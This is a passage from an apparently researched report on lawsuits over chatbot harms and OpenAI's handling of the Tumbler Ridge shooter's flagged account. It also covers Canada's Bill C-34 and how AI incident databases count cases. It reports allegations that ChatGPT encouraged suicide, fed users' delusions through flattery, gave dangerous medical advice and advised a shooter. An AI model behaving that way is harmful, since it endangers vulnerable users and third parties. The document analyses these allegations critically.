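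Joining the cases makes sense for the courts because it avoids repeating the same questioning in twelve suits. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected to question at least 20 of OpenAI's people, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. But it also postponed the part of the litigation that could show what OpenAI knew. When Murphy signed the order, the public had learned far more about OpenAI's internal decisions from the Times' interviews with employees than from discovery in these suits.

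Even when a company hands over documents, the public may not see them. Companies often ask for a protective order, which limits who may read the documents and what lawyers may put in public filings. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect "complex protective orders". One family's lawyers could therefore have proof of a danger and be unable to warn other families.

An arbitration clause in the user agreement can keep a case out of open court from the start by sending it to an arbitrator, who usually hears it in private. In September 2025 a mother told a Senate hearing that Character.AI had pushed her family's case into arbitration under terms her son accepted at 15, and had argued that those terms capped its liability at $100. Courts don't always enforce such clauses, particularly against children, but a family may spend months arguing about where it can sue.

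Time limits can exclude people who learn late that a chatbot may have played a part in a death or injury. In California the limit is generally two years, so a family that first finds the conversations three years after a death may be unable to sue. Courts sometimes count from a later date, and children have longer to sue over their own injuries. One American couple didn't discover their 29-year-old daughter's long conversations with ChatGPT until five months after she died in February 2025.

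### From single suits to a regular caseload

Garcia's October 2024 lawsuit was the first wrongful-death suit of its kind against an AI company, according to her lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project. The Tech Justice Law Project also prepared the Raine case with Edelson's firm and built it largely on what it had learned from the cases against Character.AI.

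The two groups filed their seven suits against OpenAI on 6 November 2025. Four were over the deaths of people aged 17 to 48. Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, all living users, brought the other three and said that ChatGPT had caused delusions. The lawyers said they were also looking into "dozens" of other claimants.

In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Fortune (2025) described it as the first suit to connect a chatbot to a homicide and the first chatbot death case against Microsoft. Soelberg's estate then sued OpenAI over his suicide. OpenAI failed to get that suit paused while the Adams case went ahead in state court, Daily Journal (2026) reported in April. Because the two suits arise from one incident, a count of lawsuits will include it twice.

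The range of alleged harms widened in 2026. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor sued in July, alleging that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* says he also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. The parents of a woman with epilepsy made the same accusation in October. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to reduce the medicine that was keeping her alive.

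Plaintiffs in these cases may have an advantage over those in cases about a suicide or a delusion, because a doctor can say what the correct advice would have been and what the delay or the missed medicine probably did. They must still show that the patient would have followed better advice.

Other plaintiffs have sued over violence against third parties, including a shooting in Canada and one at Florida State University. In the Florida case, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's legal argument that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That argument commits the company to a position on what it knew, which companies seldom take when a reporter asks for comment.

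Paul Hebert, a user who survived, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Tech Observer (2026) reports his allegation that the company didn't respond to four notifications about suicide that he sent in 2025. If discovery turns up those messages with their dates, they will show when OpenAI could have known.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) has the best recent figures for the number of suits. By 18 October, Tech Justice Law, as the group now calls itself, had filed 16 complaints against OpenAI in California's state courts, four of them that week. (The group's press release lists only three of those four; Tech Justice Law, 2026.) Soelberg's estate and a woman widowed by the Florida State shooting have each sued in federal court, bringing the total to at least 18 injury suits by private plaintiffs against OpenAI. The true number is higher, because other law firms also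 have cases in the state courts. These figures exclude Character.AI's settled cases and a father's suit against Google over its Gemini chatbot.

State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June and eight more states on 14 October. They mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, and their examples include harms that no family would take to court alone, such as bad tax advice and damage to critical thinking. But Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states share the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical, so the eight filings are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight.

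### Which harms reach a courtroom

Lawyers in injury cases often work for a share of any winnings and pay the costs until the case ends. A case that needs dozens of witnesses is therefore worth bringing only if the damages could be large, so lawyers tend to favour cases involving deaths and serious injuries. Someone who has slowly lost touch with friends because of a companion app could claim very little in damages, even if thousands of others have had the same experience.

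The case also needs a plaintiff and a record. When a user dies, a relative has to know that the chatbot was involved, be able to get into the phone, and be willing to sue. If a man lived alone and deleted his chats, no one will sue, although OpenAI or another company might still hold part of the record. Living plaintiffs have become more common, and Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes another. But they must have recovered enough insight to see the conversations as harmful before they can sue, so lawsuits, like the support group's web form, miss people who have not.

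The defendant must be able to pay. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft can, which helps explain why Garcia sued Google as well as the much smaller Character.AI. A developer with two employees and a companion app may have no money, no insurance and no office in the country. A Belgian man died in 2023 after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot on Chai, a small app. His widow gave the logs to journalists, and no lawsuit over his death appears to have followed.

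Most of these suits are filed in American courts, but not all the plaintiffs are American. Brooks lives in Canada, and Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* covers a Canadian mother who sued in California over her daughter's death. The epilepsy patient was a Chinese national, and the family of a Lebanese 15-year-old, Mathias Habib, sued in San Francisco in October. A foreign family that finds an American lawyer can sue OpenAI where the company has its headquarters, but this option doesn't help someone harmed by a chatbot whose maker has no presence in the United States.

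A few law firms also shape the accusations. In their motion, the lawyers behind the November suits described all eight cases as involving the same version of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), the same design features, and harm in or after April 2025. These similarities could be a real safety signal, since OpenAI had recently made GPT-4o more flattering, but lawyers who choose their clients and write the complaints together will also produce similar complaints. Adam Raine died two weeks before the widely criticized GPT-4o update of 25 April, so that update can't explain his death.

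Some of the uniformity plainly comes from boilerplate. The motion attributes Raine's death to harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder", although his parents' complaint is about suicidal thoughts. It also gives another dead man's age as 32 on one page and 26 on another. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, recommends the motion as useful but warns that it is "a partisan presentation". Court papers are therefore a poor source of diagnoses for anyone compiling statistics.

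### Reporters and lawyers

For some cases, it is possible to tell whether the public first heard of the chatbot's role from a reporter or from a lawsuit.

| Case | First public account of the chatbot's role | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian user of Chai | Press, 2023 | None known |
| Sewell Setzer | Suit and press together, October 2024 | October 2024 |
| Adam Raine | Suit and press together, August 2025 | August 2025 |
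| Allan Brooks | Press, August 2025 | November 2025 |
| Suzanne Adams | Press, August 2025 | December 2025 |
| Florida pastor | Suit, July 2026 | July 2026 |

Reporters covered the Brooks and Adams cases three to four months before lawyers filed complaints. Someone had brought them both stories, but the reporters checked them themselves. The pastor's case became news because he sued, and his illness would probably have stayed private otherwise.

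The Raine case is harder to classify. Tech Justice Law's press release *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) came out on the day the lawsuit was filed, and so did Kashmir Hill's long profile of Adam in the Times. Hill must have been working on it before the complaint was public. Adam's parents had found the conversations, so neither she nor the lawyers detected the harm. Hill and the lawyers made it public at a time that the family and its lawyers chose.

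Reporters have practical reasons to wait for a lawsuit. American law generally protects an accurate report of what a court filing alleges, even if the allegation turns out to be false. A newspaper that prints the same accusation from an interview faces a much greater risk of a libel suit. This may help explain why, in Chung and colleagues' sample, nearly all the articles that could be coded for legal action mentioned it. Complaints also include dates, quotations and a named plaintiff, so a reporter can write the story quickly.

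The lawyers benefit from the coverage in return. It puts pressure on the company, and other families learn from it that a chatbot might have been involved in a death they had never connected with one. Some of the "dozens" of people whose cases the firms were investigating by November 2025 may have come forward after the Raine story.

Complaints also draw on journalism for facts that the families couldn't have known. The Raines' lawyers, citing "reports", allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a single week. They also quote an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The lawyers had no internal documents when they filed, so they relied heavily on what employees had already said in public or to the press about OpenAI's conduct. A newspaper that covers the allegation about rushed testing may therefore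 be repeating another newspaper's reporting, in which case a reader who has seen both stories has only one source for the claim.

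## The Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether an employee ever read any flags on Adam Raine's messages, but staff did know about the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that staff considered telling the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. The company banned the account but didn't tell the police.

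On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI's monitoring had detected a warning sign more than seven months earlier. The public learned of it from The Wall Street Journal ten days after the attack.

### From the flag to the newspaper

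According to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the account and human reviewers then decided that the user had broken OpenAI's rules. The reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning" that would justify referring her to the police.

O'Leary didn't mention any disagreement. The Journal, whose story The Standard summarized, reported that about a dozen employees had debated what to do. Some thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the police, but the leaders decided against it.

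OpenAI happened to meet British Columbia officials on 11 February, the day after the attack. The province says nobody from the company mentioned the account, according to 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*. The next day OpenAI asked the province how to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which was investigating the killings. The company's silence at the meeting may have been innocent, though it looks bad. The people there may not have known about a ban from the previous summer, and OpenAI could hardly have looked for the account before it had the shooter's name.

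| Date | Event | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI flags, reviews and bans the account | 225 to 254 days before |
| 10 February 2026 | The attack | 0 |
| 11 February | OpenAI meets British Columbia officials | 1 |
| 12 February | OpenAI starts contacting the RCMP | 2 |
| 20 February | The Journal reports the flag and the staff debate | 10 |
| 26 February | OpenAI says it would now refer the account | 16 |
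| 24 September | Mother Jones reports what was in the chats | 226 |

OpenAI hasn't said when the first violent message was sent, so outsiders can't calculate the detection delay exactly. The flag and the ban both came in June, so at most 29 days passed between them. The disclosure delay, counted from June, was about eight months: 227 to 256 days until the company contacted the police, and 235 to 264 until the Journal told the public. Counting from the attack instead would give two and ten days and make OpenAI look prompt.

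The Journal disclosed this incident but didn't detect it. OpenAI had gone to the RCMP eight days before the story ran, so the police or a court might eventually have made the ban public. The argument among the staff was less likely to come out, because OpenAI had little reason to volunteer it and the victims' families had no way of knowing about it.

An earlier case suggests how long the public might otherwise have waited. OpenAI says it learned of the Florida State University shooting in late April 2025, found an account it believed to be the suspect's and told the police. Details of those chats became public about a year later, after a local television station got them from a state's attorney's office, Mother Jones (2026) reported in April.

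### The account OpenAI missed

OpenAI's monitoring caught only Van Rootselaar's first account. After the company banned it, she opened another, although OpenAI has a system meant to catch banned users who return. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public. OpenAI then shared that account with the police as well.

It is still unknown whether the software flagged anything in the second account. If it did and nobody acted, OpenAI had two warnings. If it didn't, OpenAI's classifiers flagged her first account but missed her second, and the ban may have left the company knowing less about her than before.

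A company's monitoring can also miss users whose conversations it has promised not to look at. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through paid business plans, which largely keep their conversations from OpenAI's view. An AI industry source told Mother Jones that violent threats on such plans are "often just a total blind spot". One threat assessor described half a dozen recent chatbot-related threat cases to the magazine. Most involved a risk of workplace violence, though it isn't clear whether those people were using business accounts.

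### "Imminent and credible"

OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that a referral to the police required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Its earlier description, published in August 2025, two months after the ban, was looser and said that it "may refer" a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious harm to others. It didn't refer users who threatened only themselves, because it considered their conversations too private.

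The attack came about eight months after the review, so the reviewers may have been right that it wasn't imminent. If so, they applied the rule correctly and the problem was the rule itself. Someone can think about violence for months before choosing a date, and a company that waits for a date before acting may learn it only on the day of the attack, if the user mentions it at all.

O'Leary's letter describes a more flexible rule, under which OpenAI no longer expects a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it can find a risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account under the new criteria. It also promised to give the Canadian police a direct contact, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically check the thresholds its software uses.

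If these changes were in place by the autumn, OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts it had recently banned and found the shooter's. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had brought in the experts "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the new criteria existed before the attack. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. Solomon later said that the company would recheck old cases and report any that met the new standard. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a spokesperson, when asked for comment, described other steps but didn't specifically confirm that one.

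Sam Altman apologized in April in a letter to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI hadn't alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026). David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

The families of seven victims sued that month, and thirty people who had been at the school filed complaints on 2 September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes their most serious allegation, which is that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiff believes it but doesn't know it first-hand. Jason Kwon,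 the chief strategy officer, says that the investigators report to him and that it is "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. OpenAI's internal messages from June 2025 could probably settle this if the plaintiffs obtain them in discovery.

Eby blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying the company had walked away from mediation, and announced the province intended to join the litigation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

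It is hard to know whether a call to the police in June would have saved anyone. Officers had dealt with Van Rootselaar several times and had detained her under the Mental Health Act more than once. In 2023 they went to her home after she started a fire. They had also taken guns from the house and later returned them, though the authorities say she didn't use those guns in the attack. Roblox, a gaming platform, had also banned her. The police already had many warnings and hadn't prevented the attack. But because they knew her history, they could have judged the significance of ChatGPT's flag better than a reviewer in San Francisco who knew only what she had typed.

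### Rare events and false alarms

False positives already make it hard to count users with psychosis, and people planning a massacre are far rarer. If a company reported every flagged conversation to the police, most of the reports would therefore be about harmless people, even if its software were very accurate.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 800 million people use a chatbot and 80 of them are planning a serious attack. The software flags 90% of the planners and one in 10,000 of the other users. Employees review the flags. Under a strict rule, they refer 90% of the flagged planners and 1% of the flagged harmless users. Under a lenient rule, they refer 97% and 5%.

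| | Planning an attack | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 80 | 799,999,920 |
| Flagged by the software | 72 | about 80,000 |
| Referred to the police, strict rule | 65 | 800 |
| Referred to the police, lenient rule | 70 | 4,000 |

For every planner the software flags, it also flags about 1,100 people who would never hurt anyone. They might be writing a thriller or angry at an ex-husband. Human review greatly reduces the number of mistaken referrals, but even under the strict rule the police would get 12 harmless people for each dangerous one. Switching to the lenient rule finds five more planners but adds 3,200 mistaken referrals.

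Those mistakes can hurt people. OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that an unannounced police visit to someone's home can be distressing. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that such monitoring "produces lots of false alarms" and that the police have often mishandled the reports they did get.

The arithmetic is a strong argument against forwarding raw flags, but a much weaker one against reporting the Tumbler Ridge account. Human reviewers had already examined that account, and some of them wanted to report it. In the example, one in 13 of the people referred under the strict rule is planning an attack, and those odds surely justify a call to the local police. An officer with the user's name can check for earlier incidents before deciding whether to visit.

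OpenAI hasn't published how many accounts it flags for violence, reviews or refers, so outsiders can't replace the invented numbers with real ones. A person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety work told Mother Jones that flagged accounts are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's activity. But even 0.01% of 800 million users would be 80,000 people.

### Who should set the threshold

Federal ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February and threatened to legislate if it didn't change its procedures quickly, The Logic reported. Eby had already called for a consistent national threshold at which AI companies would have to report people who plot or threaten violence.

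The case for such a law is that each company now writes its own rule, and the employees who apply it work for a business that could be hurt by either reporting a user or not reporting them. Reporting users can damage customers' trust, and a report that becomes public links the product to violence. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that banning the account looked like an attempt to "limit their corporate risk", since the user could go to another chatbot. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are "the same people who make money from it".

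Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, said in an interview for The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that companies should tell the police about a threat that seriously worries them, even if it isn't imminent. But she called reporting every suspicion "just not workable", because the police don't have the capacity and much of the behaviour would be harmless. She also said a legal minimum would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had. If she is right, having such a law in force in June 2025 might have made no difference.

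Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects mainly on privacy grounds. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues that low thresholds for reporting to the police would expose ordinary users to investigations and encourage companies to watch them more closely. He would first require companies to publish their rules for escalating a case and their yearly totals of reports to the police. If the rules then looked too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

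Geist also thinks that a conversation with a chatbot is closer to a private message than to a social media post. In 2021 the federal government floated both proactive monitoring and compulsory reports to the police, and dropped them after heavy criticism. Its next bill, in 2024, exempted private messages and said that companies didn't have to search for harmful content. Geist warns in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that extending the 2024 bill to chatbots would remove the protections the government had added in response to that criticism.

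OpenAI already scans conversations, though, so part of the intrusion that worries Geist happens without any law. Parliament could require companies to report only what they have already found, which would require no new scanning. But this could tempt companies to look less, because a company that never reviews its users' chats would have nothing to report.

*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a paper from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, calls for urgent legislation covering chatbots, with risk assessments, published safety plans and an independent regulator. It warns against beginning with police reports, a "reporting-first approach" that would raise constitutional and privacy problems and neglect how companies design their chatbots. A better-designed chatbot might calm an angry user months before anyone had to decide whether to call the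 police.

### What the chats allegedly contained

For seven months after the attack, the public knew that OpenAI had banned the shooter's first account over talk of gun violence, but had seen almost nothing from either account. On 24 September 2026, Mother Jones published an article by Mark Follman, its national affairs editor, alleging that ChatGPT had advised the shooter.

Follman told Vennavally-Rao (*Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026) that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter. He added that the chatbot had sometimes pushed back or refused. But Follman's article doesn't describe its sources, as The Canadian Press pointed out in *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). Readers therefore can't tell who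 supplied the chats or why, or what is in the portions he didn't see.

Jeff Horwitz also protected his source for Meta's rules, but Meta confirmed that his document was genuine. OpenAI has not confirmed the quotations from the chats. Follman says it declined to answer any questions about his reporting, including whether its systems had flagged the second account. The parent company of Mother Jones is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the magazine disclosed in its April article. For now, the quotations are allegations from one newsroom, though none of this shows they are false, and OpenAI could easily challenge them if they were. Joveski (2026) covered another media report on the chats in November.

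The police had probably read them long before. An RCMP spokesman said investigators had used every legal means to get information from digital platforms, and that every company they asked had complied. The article's contents were new mainly to the public and politicians. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, called the details "shocking" and demanded strict, mandatory regulation. She then asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable.

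The federal government was less receptive to that idea. The justice minister's office replied that the criminal law already applies to technology companies as it does to others, and pointed to a bill then before Parliament. The Canadian Press article *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Mark Carney as promising that Parliament would take up the issue that session, though it wasn't clear whether he meant the same bill. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thinks existing offences together with the bill would be enough.

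### Bill C-34

Marc Miller, the culture minister, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Public debate has mostly been about its ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but the bill also has a division on chatbots.

The chatbot rules in *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) cover publicly available chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship and have more users than a threshold the government has yet to set. The government could add a smaller service if it posed a significant risk, so the rules could extend to obscure companion apps that reporters and lawyers tend to miss.

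The online harms bill would require companies to reduce the risk that their chatbots produce harmful content, such as material inciting violence, or encourage suicide or serious violence. Companies would also have to deal with chatbots that pose as humans or licensed professionals, or that manipulate users into emotional attachments that could cut them off from other people. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The maximum fine would be C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher (Osman and Patriquin, 2026, *Online harms bill would give new regulator power to slap massive fines*).

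The bill would make a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, issue guidelines on when a chatbot company "should notify" the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That wording doesn't mention imminence, so the guidelines could set a much lower threshold than OpenAI used in June 2025. But the bill doesn't require companies to report dangerous users to the police, and it says that they needn't search for harmful content.

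The bill does require something close to Geist's proposal. Each company would have to give the commission a digital safety plan and publish a version of it. The plan would include any criteria the company has for contacting the police, how many times it did so, and which forces it contacted. The published version would omit the circumstances of each referral to protect investigations. Companies could also leave out trade secrets and confidential technical information, and some might try to withhold their criteria on that ground. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* likewise contrasts these transparency duties with a duty to report.

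These figures would have a large gap because the bill would require companies to count the cases they referred, but not those they considered referring and decided against. OpenAI's plan for 2025 would therefore have omitted the Tumbler Ridge account. If companies also reported the number of rejected referrals, even without details, the commission would at least know where to start asking questions.

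Some less noticed clauses might have helped more. An employee who disagreed with a decision could write to the commission and ask it to keep their identity confidential, so the people who wanted to call the police would have had an alternative to contacting a newspaper. Any member of the public in Canada could also complain to the commission about a chatbot's harmful behaviour, which would give families an office to contact. The commission could publish information about these complaints but would have to conceal which service each was about, so other users might never learn which chatbot to worry about.

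The bill would also require a social media company that takes down content inciting violence to preserve it for a year. The bill's division on chatbots has no equivalent rule, although the police and the courts may need a banned user's conversations just as much.

Safety advocates cautiously welcomed the bill. In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada said the bill's value would depend on regulations nobody has written yet. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wanted it to do more about chatbots that agree with whatever a user says.

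The House of Commons debated the bill in October and sent it to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. Geist (2026) complains in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the bill leaves dozens of key questions to later regulations. Miller told the committee he was open to amendments, and mentioned Tumbler Ridge while defending the bill. By 5 December one day of public testimony remained, and amendments were to follow in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The main disputes were about the age ban and the definition of hate speech. The Liberals have a majority, so the bill will probably pass, but officials expect that setting up the commission will take at least 18 months. Even if the bill became law early in 2027, its guidelines on calling the police would be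 unlikely to appear before the second half of 2028.

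## Incident databases built from the news

Canada's planned regulator is unlikely to start taking complaints about chatbots before the second half of 2028. For now, anyone who wants to count chatbot incidents across companies will probably start with one of three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, or the AIAAIC Repository.

All three get most of their material from the news, so they organize what the press has found and can't serve as an independent check on it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which drew on all three to study responses to AI failures, warns that its findings cover only what was visible in the media. If a death appears in all three, the entries may come from the same newspaper story.

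### How a news story becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database began when a research assistant, Sam Yoon, picked keywords from links that two researchers had already collected, searched Google for them, and read whatever looked relevant in the first three pages of results. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that nobody was required to report AI failures, so the project settled for incidents notorious enough to reach the popular or research press.

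Today anyone can submit a report through a web form. Most submissions are news articles, though the editors also accept court filings, academic papers and social media posts. An editor checks that the report alleges harm or near harm involving an AI system, then attaches it to an existing incident or opens a new one. Each incident's entry lists a date, the company allegedly responsible and the people allegedly harmed. By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

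Only 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, and most of them send in articles they happen to read. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that a handful of people had each submitted hundreds of reports, and that the most active were current or former editors. The number of incidents recorded therefore depends partly on how much time these people have. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes a dip in reports for 2022 to data collection rather than to a safer year.

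Editors merge reports about the same event. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 826*, on Sewell Setzer's death, has 38 reports, the first of which is his mother's legal complaint. Sorting cases is harder when a popular product fails many people in the same way. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that if a case has the same causes, harms and AI system as an earlier one, the project files it as a "variant" of the first.

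A variant doesn't need to have appeared anywhere else, so a family could in principle report a case that no journalist has covered. But the case has to resemble an incident already in the database, so a new kind of harm can't be added this way, and that earlier incident almost certainly came from public reports.

Since 2023 the editors have also tagged official responses from the developers and deployers of the systems involved, but Richards and colleagues found responses for only 5.8% of new incidents. The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation databases, but unlike them it has no specialist investigators, so its editors seldom know more than the reporters did.

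AIAAIC works in much the same way. Its editors review submissions from the public, and Sidhu and colleagues note that it also includes events that could have caused harm but didn't.

### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's monitor has hardly any human editing. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process, which runs every day:

1. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, processes more than 150,000 articles and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The OECD takes the events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day.
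2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, throws out events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify the individual articles too, and the most common label wins. If two of an incident's three articles describe only a hazard, it becomes a hazard.
4. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type and severity of harm. It works from three articles in different outlets.
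5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether any of them is about the same thing. If none is, the monitor creates a new entry.

By mid-2026 the OECD's database had recorded 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD gives two rates for new entries on the same web page, around 10 a day and around 30 a day.

All three models come from OpenAI, so OpenAI's own models determine whether a story about ChatGPT counts as an incident. There is no sign that they favor ChatGPT, and if anything their summaries can be too harsh, as the entries on Adam Raine's death show. The OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) presented the claims as his parents' allegations. Eight months later, *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) stated as fact that ChatGPT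 had encouraged self-harm and failed to trigger its safety protocols, although no court had ruled on those claims. The OECD warns that it doesn't verify the information in the monitor. Human editors at the AI Incident Database put "allegedly" or "reportedly" in nearly every sentence about the case.

Those two entries also show a problem with how the monitor merges articles. It adds articles to an entry for only four days after the event, and later articles are likely to become a separate incident. That may work for a car crash, but a chatbot death can return to the news for years. Raine's death has at least three entries, including the OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), which appeared in November, when OpenAI answered the complaint. Setzer's has at least two, the OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns*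 (2024) and, 11 months later, the OECD's *AI Chatbot Conversations Linked to Teen Suicide in the US* (2025).

The AI Incident Database also sometimes counts a case twice. Its *Incident 951* covers a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI chatbots posing as therapists, and draws on Setzer's death. The editors note the overlap, though, so a careful researcher can correct for it.

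### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six successive filters that an incident passes through before it enters a database. The last column gives examples, some from real cases of chatbot harm and others hypothetical but plausible.

| Filter | What has to happen | How a chatbot case can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and is detectable | A user drifts away from friends over two years |
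| Attribution | Someone recognizes that AI was involved | Jim's hospital ward lets him go on talking to Grok |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | The user deletes the chats |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | Danish psychiatrists' notes stay in patients' files |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | No contributor reads the local newspaper |
| Scope | The case fits the database's definition | The report alleges no harm or near harm |

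Biases at the filters multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of harm has an 80% chance of getting through each of the six filters and another has a 50% chance. About 26% of the first kind (0.8⁶) would end up in the database but only 1.6% of the second, a 17-fold difference.

The researchers' example of an incident likely to enter a database is an American chatbot producing a shocking reply, which spreads on social media and prompts a statement from the company. Their example of an unlikely entry is a credit-scoring system that penalizes people from certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. Nobody affected can afford to challenge it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

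The shocking reply may have hurt no one, while the credit system may have hurt thousands. The same could easily happen with two chatbots. A companion app that isolates its users in Indonesia would have to get past all six filters to get into the database, while a screenshot that embarrasses an American company would probably be there within a week.

### Trying to count conversations about self-harm

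Mengesha and colleagues started from these databases when estimating how often chatbots responded badly to US users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They had a language model search the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimate how many instances of harm each one represented. For 2024, the model found two entries, both about individual suicides, and estimated two instances. For 2025, it found twelve entries and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 instances.

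Six of the twelve entries were about individual people. Three were about safety tests in which chatbots gave researchers bad answers, so there was no victim. The last three were composites, entries that cover many people: the psychologists' warning about Character.AI, OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and an assessment of chatbot personas apparently designed to promote suicide and other harms. The OpenAI and persona entries account for nearly the whole total.

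If the figures are taken literally, the harm grew at least 5,000-fold in a year, but the increase is largely due to a statistic OpenAI published and a survey of personas. OpenAI's statistic covers users who show signs of suicidal thinking, including any who got a good reply, so it doesn't answer the researchers' question. The model's range also doesn't fit OpenAI's percentage, which works out at more than a million people a week.

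The OECD's monitor was no better for counting cases. It had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed composites and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, involving four people. Families had sued OpenAI over five deaths by early November 2025, so the final count must have left out some well-publicized cases.

Since neither database could answer the question, the researchers estimated exposure and harm from other public figures:

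1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users (140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025) and filled in the months between.
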